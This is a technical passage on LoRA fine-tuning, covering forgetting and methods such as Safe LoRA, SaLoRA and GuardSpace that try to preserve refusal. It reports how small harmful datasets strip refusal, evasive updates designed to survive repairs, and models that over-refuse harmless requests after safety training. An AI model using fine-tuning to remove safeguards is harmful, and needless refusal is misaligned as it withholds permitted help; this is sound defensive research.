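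LoRA seems to be one of the better adapter designs for limiting forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that it had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, again with learning rates chosen by task score. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still improved LoRA's trade-off between learning and forgetting by adding an explicit penalty to training.

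### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the cause of forgetting in the weight matrices. Any matrix W is a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along the direction vᵢ, multiplies it by the singular value σᵢ and outputs the result along the direction uᵢ. The directions uᵢ and vᵢ are the matrix's singular vectors, and those with the largest singular values are its principal directions.

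To find new directions, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the ten output vectors with the largest singular values in each fine-tuned matrix. They compared each one with every output vector of the reference matrix, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If a vector's highest similarity fell below a threshold, they called it an intruder dimension. A vector can be nearly perpendicular to every reference vector even though the reference vectors together span the whole space. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the reference vectors has a cosine of only 1/64, or about 0.016, with each.

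LoRA models, including Llama-2-7B models with rank-256 adapters, had many intruder dimensions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. At rank 2,048, LoRA's intruder dimensions disappeared. Shuttleworth and colleagues then studied forgetting more closely in RoBERTa-base, a small model they fine-tuned on six classification tasks. With the scaling constant α set to twice the rank, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at about the same task accuracy, so it didn't forget less because it had learned less. However, they used only one learning rate for full fine-tuning, and a lower one might have closed the gap.

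The advantage depended on LoRA's settings. With α fixed at 8, task accuracy was about the same, but the models forgot much more and had intruders at every rank. These models' updates were also concentrated in fewer directions. At rank 64, fixing α at 8 reduces the scaling factor α/r from 2 to 0.125, so a smaller scaling factor doesn't guarantee less forgetting. In another experiment, Shuttleworth and colleagues varied the learning rate of a rank-8 adapter on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After five epochs, accuracy was similar at all learning rates, but higher rates produced more intruders and forgetting. At the highest rates, LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

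To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the team shrank the largest one in each matrix after training. In a rank-256 Llama model trained on mathematics, reducing it to 30% of its size removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking existing directions with similar singular values made forgetting worse. But in the rank-16 version of the same model, shrinking the intruders by the same amount lowered test accuracy by 15% while removing 46.5% of the forgetting.

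Intruders also accumulated when RoBERTa learned six tasks in sequence, with a new adapter trained for each task and merged into the weights before the next. Under this procedure, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and fastest at the lowest ranks. The BERT study found the opposite, so the claim that "LoRA forgets less" doesn't reliably extend to repeated fine-tuning.

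### When an adapter becomes too strong

Intruders appear only when part of an update is strong enough to compete with the directions already in the matrix. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, estimated how strong that is for each layer. Their formula is

s* = θ / (γσ₁(BA)),

where γ is LoRA's scaling factor, σ₁(BA) is the adapter's largest singular value and θ is a threshold calculated from the singular values of the reference matrix. The calculation assumes that the update points in a random direction relative to that matrix. If s* is 2, the adapter could be twice as strong before an intruder appears. If s* is below 1, the adapter is already past the threshold.

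The formula predicted the measured threshold to within a factor of two in 82% of 9,840 layer tests. Using an adapter's median measured threshold for all its layers did slightly better, at 83%, but the formula doesn't need those measurements. It also predicted fairly well which layers would have intruders in the trained model.

The results differed greatly between models. With the same training recipe and rank 256, none of the adapted layers in OLMo-2-7B had intruders, compared with 8% to 17% in Qwen and Llama and 91% in Mistral-7B. Xie and Alanwar measured forgetting by perplexity on Wikipedia text, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the text. Mistral's perplexity rose by 4.71 after fine-tuning. Halving the learning rate cut the rise to 1.12 and the share of layers with intruders to 27%, while accuracy on GSM8K rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. For Qwen, halving the learning rate cut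 the rise in perplexity only from 0.35 to 0.14, so someone who tested only Qwen could easily conclude that the learning rate hardly mattered.

Xie and Alanwar tested whether the location of an update mattered as well as its size. They doubled the strength of Mistral's adapter and applied it either only to the layers it pushed past the threshold or only to the other layers, keeping the total length of the update the same. Perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they updated the layers past the threshold, and to 39 when they updated the others. With Qwen and Llama, the damage differed between the two cases by a factor of only about 1.5, so the extreme result may be particular to Mistral.

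### Adding refusal while keeping ability

In the experiments described so far, researchers added a skill and measured what general ability the model lost. Developers can also use LoRA to teach a capable model to refuse. Training a reasoning model to refuse often makes it worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tried to avoid this effect by using adapters on the MLP matrices.

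In one experiment, researchers used LoRA and full fine-tuning to train three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, to respond to harmful requests with a short thought about not answering and then a refusal. They tested safety on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and BeaverTails, but not on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. They tested reasoning on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), science questions (GPQA) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP). LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept reasoning close to its original level, with small losses in some cases. Full fine-tuning reduced reasoning accuracy substantially.

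Rank 1 was enough in the 14-billion-weight model, where it gave the best trade-off on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. An MLP in these models has gate and up-projection matrices, which expand each token's list of numbers, and a down-projection matrix, which shrinks it again. Adapting only the up-projection worked about as well as adapting all three, and better on the programming tests. Of the model's 48 layers, adapting layers 17 to 32 gave a better trade-off than adapting layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40.

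Part of adapters' advantage over full fine-tuning may come from the learning rate. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods, although Thinking Machines found that the best rates for the two differ tenfold. They also mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer programming questions. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean the models had lost the ability to program.

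They explain LoRA's success with a linear model in which the old and new tasks use perpendicular directions. If a developer gives the adapter more rank than the new task needs, the loss on the old task is at most about

C × excess rank / intrinsic dimension of the old task,

where C is the loss from predicting zero every time. The intrinsic dimension is the stable rank of the old task's weights. With an excess rank of 4, the bound is 4% of C for an old task of dimension 100 but 50% for one of dimension 8. Refusal training should therefore do little harm to a complex ability such as reasoning. In the same model, full fine-tuning forgets the old task completely, but only because the proof assumes training until convergence. The new data contain only faint noise along the old task's directions, so gradient descent erases that task slowly, and a run that stopped after learning the new task could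 keep most of it.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried LoRA on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model, and found no good trade-off between safety and following instructions. They suggest that following instructions has a lower dimension than reasoning, but they didn't measure this. The model was also much smaller than the others, so its size could explain the result.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on ordinary instruction-tuned models. The safety data consisted of about 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe answers. The learning rate was ten times as high for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives results for SFT on safety data alone.

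| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks (%) | MMLU (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.80 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.30 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.45 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.70 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
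| | LoRA | 7.15 | 53.4 | 12.6 |

LoRA kept far more ability than full fine-tuning in every model, but in Qwen and Mistral it also left more jailbreaks working. The Llama result is the clearest comparison because both methods stopped nearly all the jailbreaks.

The collapse on MMLU probably reflects excessive refusal more than lost knowledge. The test offers four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, well above the 9.3% and 6.3% in the table. Mou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right option, and on inspection they found that these models often refused harmless instructions. Mixing 12,000 general examples into full fine-tuning raised Llama's MMLU score to 63.4%, above its original level. But with the mixture, Qwen scored 61.4% on MATH-500 and 16.25% of jailbreaks succeeded. LoRA did better on both measures.

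### Size, rank and direction

Mou and colleagues found that LoRA preserved more ability than full fine-tuning even though its updates were larger in most layers. LoRA's higher learning rate may explain the size of its updates, but not why they did less damage. This is another case where the size of a weight change is a poor guide to forgetting.

The Fisher formula allows for this because an update's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. Liu and colleagues use a simpler version for one layer, in which forgetting is roughly proportional to the average of ‖ΔW x‖², where x is the layer's input on pretraining text. A large update can therefore do little damage if it acts mainly on directions in which those inputs have small components.

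In Mou and colleagues' models, LoRA changed internal states less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreaks. Adapters trained on finance or code damaged general ability more than the safety adapter did, so preserving general ability depends on the task as well as on LoRA.

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA puts safety into a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one the model already uses. They compared the top eight input directions of each update with the top eight of the original matrix. The highest cosines were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. But LoRA's input directions come from the matrix A, which starts out random, and by a rough calculation, random directions in a model of this size would give a highest cosine of about 0.06. The low overlap may therefore come from initialization rather than from safety training. A full-rank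 square matrix also responds to every input direction, so an update can avoid the matrix's strongest directions but not all of them.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the idea more directly by removing from a trained adapter any overlap with the original matrix's top 64 directions. This made the model less safe until they scaled up the rest of the adapter, and the gains in reasoning were modest and inconsistent. Overlap with the strongest directions therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of lost ability.

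Mou and colleagues' result also appears to conflict with Shuttleworth and colleagues' work on intruders, where directions unlike the original ones cause forgetting. But Mou and colleagues compared input directions, which determine the prompts that activate an update, while Shuttleworth and colleagues compared output directions, which determine what the update adds to the layer's output. An update that ordinary text activates only weakly can still be harmful if it is strong enough to add a large new component to the output.

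Of the possible causes of forgetting, rank has the weakest support. Models trained at lower ranks forgot less in Biderman and colleagues' experiments, but they had worse trade-offs in Liu and colleagues' and forgot the most when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained on several tasks in sequence. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports nearly identical forgetting at ranks from 1 to 32 when the tasks used sufficiently different directions, though the match was looser on real benchmarks. Rank probably matters mostly because it affects how concentrated the update is. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning spread its update over roughly 350 to 400 directions per matrix, so no single component came close to counting as an intruder.

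### What a testable claim has to specify

The claim that LoRA preserves ability can be tested only for a specific base model, dataset and adapter. The adapter's description has to include its rank, the matrices it changes, α, the optimizer, the learning rate and the length of training. The learning rate deserves the most attention because, in more than 3,000 experiments on LoRA and its variants, He and colleagues found that performance was more sensitive to it than to any other setting they explored.

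Testing the claim also requires a rule for comparing the two methods. A developer who cares mainly about task score can reasonably choose the learning rate that gives the best score. To find out whether LoRA itself protects earlier abilities, the experimenter should search learning rates and training lengths for both methods, then compare what they retain at equal task performance. For refusal training, this means comparing them at equal safety and measuring wrong answers and needless refusals separately. If a model will go through several rounds of fine-tuning, the test should also include several rounds, along with any merging of adapters.

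A specific version of the claim would be that, after instruction tuning Llama-2-7B on a given code dataset with AdamW, a rank-256 adapter scores higher on three named tests than any full fine-tuning run with the same HumanEval score. Biderman and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they didn't compare against full fine-tuning at lower learning rates. Even if true, the claim would cover only those three tests, not refusal.

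## Refusal after fine-tuning with plain and projected adapters

LoRA did not prevent the loss of refusal that researchers reported in 2023 after harmful and even benign fine-tuning. Newer models have been just as easy to damage with harmful data. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on only ten harmful examples, and both models then complied with two thirds to three quarters of the harmful requests in three benchmarks.

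Full fine-tuning on harmful examples weakens refusal only slightly more than training low-rank adapters does. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 grade answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Training on a hundred harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average score from 1.06 to 4.71 with full fine-tuning and to 4.66 with rank-8 adapters on only the query and value matrices. This fits the earlier calculation that changing a single direction can be enough to reverse a refusal.

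The effect of benign data is much less consistent. In *SaLoRA* (2025), Li, Si and colleagues trained four chat models for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. With rank-16 adapters, the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer rose from 0% to 23.7% in Llama-2-7B and from 1.4% to 11.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Doubling the rank to 32 increased the damage in one model and reduced it in the other three. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that benign fine-tuning with LoRA instead raised a small Llama model's refusal rate, from 82% to 95%.

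*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests that benign data do damage when they train a model to answer where it would otherwise have refused, which could explain the variation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score was 1.01 before training and 1.00 after training on a benign dataset, but it rose as high as 2.03 when the same benign answers followed prompts that the model tended to refuse. The experiment used 100 source examples and one seed, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

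### Choosing the direction with Safe LoRA

If a low-rank update can still be harmful, a developer can also try to restrict its directions. A layer turns an input x into Wx, and the update adds ΔW x to that output. Multiplying ΔW by a fixed matrix on the left limits what the update can add to the output, while multiplying it on the right limits which parts of the input can affect the update. The fixed matrix is usually an orthogonal projection, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace and removes the rest.

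Safe LoRA multiplies on the left, after training has finished, and needs no data. It does need two versions of the model: the aligned one that the developer fine-tuned and the base model from which it came. For each adapted matrix, the software first computes the difference

V = W_aligned − W_base,

which contains everything that instruction and safety training changed. It then builds the projection onto the output directions in V,

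C = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ,

and measures the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the update stays as it was. Hsu and colleagues chose this rule because they suspect that updates pointing away from V are what damages safety. But V also records how the model learned to hold a conversation, so it isn't a pure measure of safety training.

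A layer with one input and two outputs is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that alignment training changed its weights by V = (3, 4), written as a column. Then VᵀV = 25, and

C = (1/25) × [9, 12; 12, 16] = [0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64],

where the semicolon separates the rows. If fine-tuning adds the update (2, 1), the projection is

(0.36 × 2 + 0.48 × 1, 0.48 × 2 + 0.64 × 1) = (1.2, 1.6).

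The projected update has length 2 and the original has length 2.24. For an orthogonal projection, the ratio of the two lengths is the cosine similarity, here 0.89. This is above the threshold τ of 0.35, so Safe LoRA leaves the update unchanged, including the part orthogonal to V. If fine-tuning instead adds (2, −1), the projection is (0.24, 0.32), with length 0.4 and a similarity of 0.18. This is below τ, so Safe LoRA replaces the update with its projection, which is 82% shorter.

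The exact projection may do nothing in a real model such as Llama-2-7B, whose query and value matrices are square. If V is square and has full rank, its columns span every output direction, so C is the identity matrix. Hsu and colleagues' exact version did change behavior, so probably either their V did not have full rank or the computed inverse was inaccurate.

Safe LoRA's main results use a faster formula, VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is V's length. It scales each output direction by the square of the corresponding singular value of V, divided by ‖V‖. Unlike a true projection, it therefore favors the directions that alignment training changed most, and the size of its result depends on the size of V. In the example, it turns (2, −1) into (1.2, 1.6), which is five times as long as the true projection. If V were a hundredth as large, the result would be (0.012, 0.016). In practice, Safe LoRA therefore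 changes an update's size as well as its direction.

Hsu and colleagues tested it on three kinds of data. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Usefulness is a score out of 10 on general conversation, except for the summaries, where it is the percentage overlap with reference summaries (34% before training). The last column counts every answer that contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

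| Training data | Method | Usefulness | Harmfulness (1–5) | No refusal phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 6.31 | 1.06 | 3.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 4.54 | 4.66 | 95.8 |
| | Safe LoRA | 6.34 | 1.06 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 50.7% | 2.63 | 45.5 |
| | Safe LoRA | 49.8% | 1.30 | 8.8 |
| 50,098 Alpaca examples | LoRA | 5.06 | 2.25 | 86.7 |
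| | Safe LoRA | 5.62 | 1.09 | 6.7 |

The first experiment provides little evidence about direction, because deleting the adapter would have given almost the same scores. The training data contained only harmful examples, so there was no useful skill to keep, and the team projected every adapted matrix.

The summaries are a better test because the model had something to learn. Safe LoRA kept nearly all of the improvement and removed most of the harm while changing only 7 of the 64 adapted matrices. Adding ten safety examples to the training data worked almost as well, with a harmfulness score of 1.32. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they did slightly better than Safe LoRA. The safety examples failed on Alpaca, where ten examples were a tiny share of the data.

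### Protecting the response to harmful prompts

SaLoRA also multiplies on the left, but its matrix stays in place throughout training, and its directions come from prompts instead of a base model. Li and colleagues ran about 300 harmful prompts, each with a safe answer, through the reference model. For each adapted matrix, they recorded the outputs and found the 32 directions that account for most of them. If the columns of U are those directions, the fixed matrix is

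C = I − UUᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The adapter becomes C·BA, so whatever training does to A and B, the update can't change the layer's output along the 32 protected directions.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the protected direction is also (0.6, 0.8), which is V scaled to length 1. SaLoRA then turns (2, −1) into (1.76, −1.32), the part that Safe LoRA deletes. The two methods find their directions differently in real models, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But because Safe LoRA keeps updates inside a subspace associated with safety while SaLoRA keeps them out of one, a lower harm rate for either method is weak evidence that it correctly identifies where safety lies.

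SaLoRA also needs a special initialization because its projection makes training harder. With LoRA's usual initialization, the model learned less than with plain LoRA. Li and colleagues instead initialize A and B from parts of the original weights that are active on the new task, and subtract the adapter's initial contribution from the frozen weights so that the model's starting behavior doesn't change.

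After the Alpaca training described above, with rank-16 adapters, Llama Guard (Meta's safety classifier) judged the following percentages of answers to harmful requests unsafe:

| Model | Before training | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

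The comparison favors SaLoRA somewhat, because the test requests came from AdvBench, the same collection as the prompts used to choose its directions, while Safe LoRA uses no prompts. Mistral also became safer than it was before training, so SaLoRA did more than preserve that model's existing behavior.

To test usefulness, Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a commonsense reasoning dataset and averaged its accuracy over eight tests. At rank 16, SaLoRA scored 62.9% with a harm rate of 0%, and LoRA scored 59.2% with a harm rate of 7.8%. At rank 64, SaLoRA scored 65.7% with a harm rate of 0.7%, and LoRA scored 62.8% with a harm rate of 8.5%. The gain in accuracy probably comes from SaLoRA's initialization, since SaLoRA without this initialization did worse than LoRA.

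SaLoRA offers much less protection when some of the training data are openly harmful. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that training with 5% harmful data raised the attack success rate to between 94% and 96% with LoRA, and still to 84% for a Llama model and 88% for a Qwen model with SaLoRA. SaLoRA protects 32 output directions but leaves thousands of others, and training that rewards harmful answers is likely to use them.

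Null-space methods multiply on the right. The null space of a set of inputs contains every direction perpendicular to all of them, so an update restricted to it has no effect on those inputs. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, call their version GuardSpace. They run harmful prompts through the reference model and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix X. They then find the eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalue zero and build the projection P onto them. The adapter is BAP, and since Px = 0 for every recorded input x,

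(W + BAP)x = Wx.

Suppose the only harmful input is (0.6, 0.8). Then P = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36], and projection changes an update with the single row (2, −1) to (1.76, −1.32). On the harmful input, the original update adds 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4 to the output, while the projected update adds 1.76 × 0.6 − 1.32 × 0.8 = 0. On the ordinary input (1, 0), the projected update still adds 1.76, compared with 2 before projection.

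If every adapted layer has such a projection, the model's outputs on the recorded prompts stay the same however long training lasts. This avoids the drift that Springer and colleagues described, but the exact guarantee covers only the recorded inputs. Because Zhang and colleagues record only prompts, the guarantee covers the first token of an answer but not later ones. For new harmful prompts, the method relies on their inputs being similar to the recorded ones.

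There may also be no exact null space. The main experiments use 520 prompts. At eight tokens each, they give 4,160 input vectors, more than the 4,096 dimensions of most layers in Llama-2-7B, so the vectors could span the whole space and leave no eigenvalue at exactly zero. Software would then have to treat very small eigenvalues as zero, which would make the guarantee approximate.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on sentiment classification (SST-2), news classification (AG News) and mathematics problems (GSM8K), with harmful examples mixed into the data. On average over the three tasks, a moderation classifier judged 40.5% of answers to harmful prompts unsafe with LoRA, 17.6% with Safe LoRA and 2.4% with GuardSpace, which matched the original model. Average task accuracy was 67.5% with LoRA, 64.7% with Safe LoRA and 69.8% with GuardSpace. When a fifth of the GSM8K training data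 was harmful, the share of unsafe answers was 60% with LoRA and still 2.4% with GuardSpace.

GuardSpace also initializes its adapters from parts of the weights that matter little on harmful prompts, but most of the protection comes from the projection. On the mathematics task, removing this initialization raised the harm rate from 3.6% to 5.2%, while removing the projection raised it to 52%. The harm rate was 24.8% with only 120 prompts and settled at 4% to 6% with more than about 220. Zhang and colleagues didn't test GuardSpace against anyone who knew which directions it protects.

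RefusalGuard applies the same idea to the model's internal states instead of its weights. It identifies a few directions associated with refusal and adds a penalty when training moves the internal states along them, which discourages that movement without imposing a hard limit. After training on ten harmful examples, the two models that Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested complied with at most 3% of harmful requests. The penalty also lowered Llama's accuracy on GSM8K to 67%, compared with 76% after the same training with LoRA.

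### When the judge misreads the answer

Two teams tested Safe LoRA on Llama-2-7B after Alpaca training, and their results are hard to reconcile. Hsu and colleagues found that it cut the failure rate from 86.7% to 6.7%, while Li and colleagues found a drop from 23.7% to 15.7%. The teams used different ranks, learning rates, training lengths, test questions and judges.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) investigated how much such choices matter. They trained two Llama models and two Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five benign datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K, longer science questions with reasoning, multiple-choice science questions (ARC) and true-or-false reading questions (BoolQ). For each model and dataset, they used four LoRA settings, combining a rank of 16 or 64 with adapters on either the query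 and value matrices or all the linear layers. They gave each model 1,840 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. Llama Guard judged whether the answers were harmful, and for the models trained on Alpaca, a second classifier from the makers of SORRY-Bench judged whether the answers complied with the request.

Fine-tuning on ARC or BoolQ trains a model to reply with a single letter or word, and some models then replied to everything that way. When asked for help with a crime, one BoolQ model answered only "FALSE". Llama Guard labeled this reply unsafe, along with many of the single letters that Qwen-4B produced after training on ARC, even though such replies can't help anyone commit a crime. The models had lost the ability to hold a conversation, but Llama Guard, which was probably trained on few such replies, classified this as a loss of safety. Counting refusal phrases, as Hsu and colleagues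 did for one of their measures, would also misclassify these replies.

This error can make a defense look much better than it is. After ARC training, the harm rate for Qwen-4B was 48.7% with LoRA and 5.8% with Safe LoRA, and accuracy fell by only one point. But Safe LoRA also restored some of the model's ability to write full answers, so much of the apparent safety gain may come from the classifier having full answers to classify. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety to detect when answers have become incoherent.

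The judges' scores also differed on coherent answers. After Alpaca training, compliance rates were generally higher than harm rates, because models often gave a safe answer without refusing. In the smallest Llama model, the two measures sometimes moved in opposite directions during training. The results also depended on the choice of questions. Training Llama-8B on GSM8K made it look much safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests selected for clearly harmful intent.

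For the comparison with Safe LoRA, the team chose the most accurate checkpoint (saved version of the model) for each method. The table leaves out ARC and BoolQ because their answers are one word long. Each cell gives task accuracy followed by the harm rate, both in percent.

| Dataset | Model | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-1B | 9.7 / 9.4 | 35.8 / 11.2 | 32.7 / 7.2 |
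| | Llama-8B | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| | Qwen-4B | 57.7 / 27.0 | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 |
| | Qwen-8B | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Science | Llama-1B | 26.1 / 9.4 | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 |
| | Llama-8B | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| | Qwen-4B | 29.5 / 27.0 | 75.3 / 14.2 | 76.8 / 8.3 |
| | Qwen-8B | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

Safe LoRA lowered the harm rate in all four models trained on GSM8K, but on the science data it made both 8-billion-parameter models less accurate and more harmful. Plain LoRA did little damage, and Qwen-4B was far safer after either kind of training than before it, so a defense had little to fix in these cases. Testing only on Llama models and GSM8K would have made Safe LoRA look much better.

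Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report the safest Safe LoRA checkpoint for each combination. These checkpoints had lower harm rates than LoRA in 15 of 16 cases, but the comparison favors Safe LoRA because they chose the LoRA checkpoints for accuracy. The safest checkpoint can also lose most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, its accuracy was 49.7%, less than four points above the original model's.

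### Refusing too much

A test with only harmful requests can't show whether a model also refuses harmless ones. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested both kinds. With τ at 0.5, Safe LoRA reduced a fine-tuned Llama model's rate of harmful answers from 38.3% to 20.3%, compared with 5.8% for the original model. It also raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from 11.1% to 43.7%, so part of the safety gain on this model came from a general increase in refusals.

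With the same threshold, Safe LoRA slightly raised a Mistral model's rate of harmful answers, from 69.6% to 72.4%. In a separate run, increasing the threshold τ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered the rate from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's level. Developers therefore need safety tests to choose the threshold for each model, even though the method itself requires no data.

*CSULoRA* (2026) also takes its directions from the difference between the base and aligned models, but it splits each update into parts according to how well they match those directions. It keeps the fully matching part and shrinks the others instead of deleting them. This reduced harmful answers after training on harmful data while preserving most of what LoRA had learned. The paper describes the method as a practical correction, not a formal guarantee of safe behavior.

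### Shrinking the update to the same size

Safe LoRA's benefits could come simply from making updates smaller. Showing that direction matters requires comparing the projected update with the original update scaled to the same size. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about frozen layers, includes this control for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 100 harmful examples.

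Their version of Safe LoRA uses VVᵀ/σ₁², where σ₁ is the largest singular value of V. This keeps the strongest output direction in V at full size and shrinks the others. With τ at 1, it left only 8% to 17% of the updates' length. For the control, they rescaled each matrix's original update to the length of the projected one. They also projected the updates onto a random subspace of the same dimension as the alignment subspace.

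Two of the four kinds of harmful update came from ordinary training. Lee and colleagues designed the other two to survive a different repair, which deletes the two strongest directions of each update. The table shows, as a range over training runs, the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused after each treatment. The model refused more than 90% before the harmful training and at most 6% after it without treatment.

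| Harmful update | Projection | Shrinking to the same size | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, attention and MLP matrices | 88–96 | 48–78 | 2–36 |
| Ordinary, attention matrices only | 80–94 | 28–70 | 2–22 |
| Evasive, first design | 94–98 | 94–98 | 44–78 |
| Evasive, second design | 92–94 | 92–94 | 94–96 |

Shrinking ordinary updates without projecting them restored a good part of the refusals, and projection restored clearly more in both cases. This is the best evidence so far that the directions in V are related to refusal. The random subspace is a weaker control, because it left 42% to 46% of the update's length.

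For the evasive updates, projection did no better than shrinking. Both restored refusal to about its original level, which left no room for a difference to appear. Even before treatment, those updates were less than 40% as long as comparable ordinary ones, so shrinking them to a small fraction of their length left very little. Shrinking an update can therefore be enough to restore refusal. These results don't test projection against an informed attacker, because neither design targeted Safe LoRA. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that such an attacker may be able to get around Safe LoRA.

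The threshold mattered a lot here too. After ordinary harmful training, the model still refused at most 4% of harmful requests with τ at 0.5, and between 6% and 80% at 0.7, depending on the run. Refusal returned reliably only at 1. Lee and colleagues used purely harmful data in this experiment, so they couldn't measure how much of a useful skill would remain after an adapter lost more than four fifths of its length.

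## Freezing the layers or neurons linked to refusal

Projections limit the directions in which fine-tuning can update each matrix. A coarser approach is to find the part of the model that produces refusal and freeze all of it. If known layers or neurons determine whether the model refuses, and fine-tuning can't change them, the model should keep its refusal behavior.

This reasoning has two gaps. Training the layers below would change the inputs to the frozen ones, so a developer has to freeze those lower layers too. Even then, training can change how the layers above use the frozen layers' output.

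### Safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the layers that chat models use to tell malicious questions from normal ones. They first compared the vectors that the two kinds of question produce at each layer and found that the vectors diverge partway through the model. To locate the region more precisely, they scaled the weights in a range of layers and measured the effect on over-rejection, the refusal of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Such questions are close to the border between answering and refusing, so even a small change in the model can change how many of them it refuses.

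Li, Yao and colleagues found a short run of layers linked to refusal in the middle of each model, such as layers 6 to 12 of the 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), sets the gradients of these layers to zero and trains the rest of the model as usual. They report that it preserved much more of the models' safety than full fine-tuning did, with similar task performance and less computation.

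These tests trained models on either ordinary instructions or backdoor data, which teaches a model to misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Neither kind of data trains the model to answer harmful requests in general, so the results don't show whether freezing the layers would preserve refusal against data that does.

### Safety neurons

Many weights in a layer have nothing to do with refusal, so other researchers have tried to select smaller parts of the network to freeze. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) proposes that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, along with a few standard ways to refuse. A choice that simple might depend on only a small part of the network.

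They looked for that part among the model's units, meaning individual neurons in the MLPs and channels in the attention layers. They ran one set of prompts that tests general ability and another that tests safety, and gave each unit a score on each set:

importance = variance of the unit's activation × (length of its outgoing weights)².

A unit scores high if its activation varies a lot between prompts and it strongly affects the next step of the computation. Units that score low on both sets are redundant. A unit that scores much higher on one set than the other is critical for safety or utility, and the remaining units are complex, meaning they contribute to both. One flaw in the score is that a unit that is equally active on every harmful prompt has zero variance on the safety set, and so scores low there, even if it is inactive on ordinary prompts.

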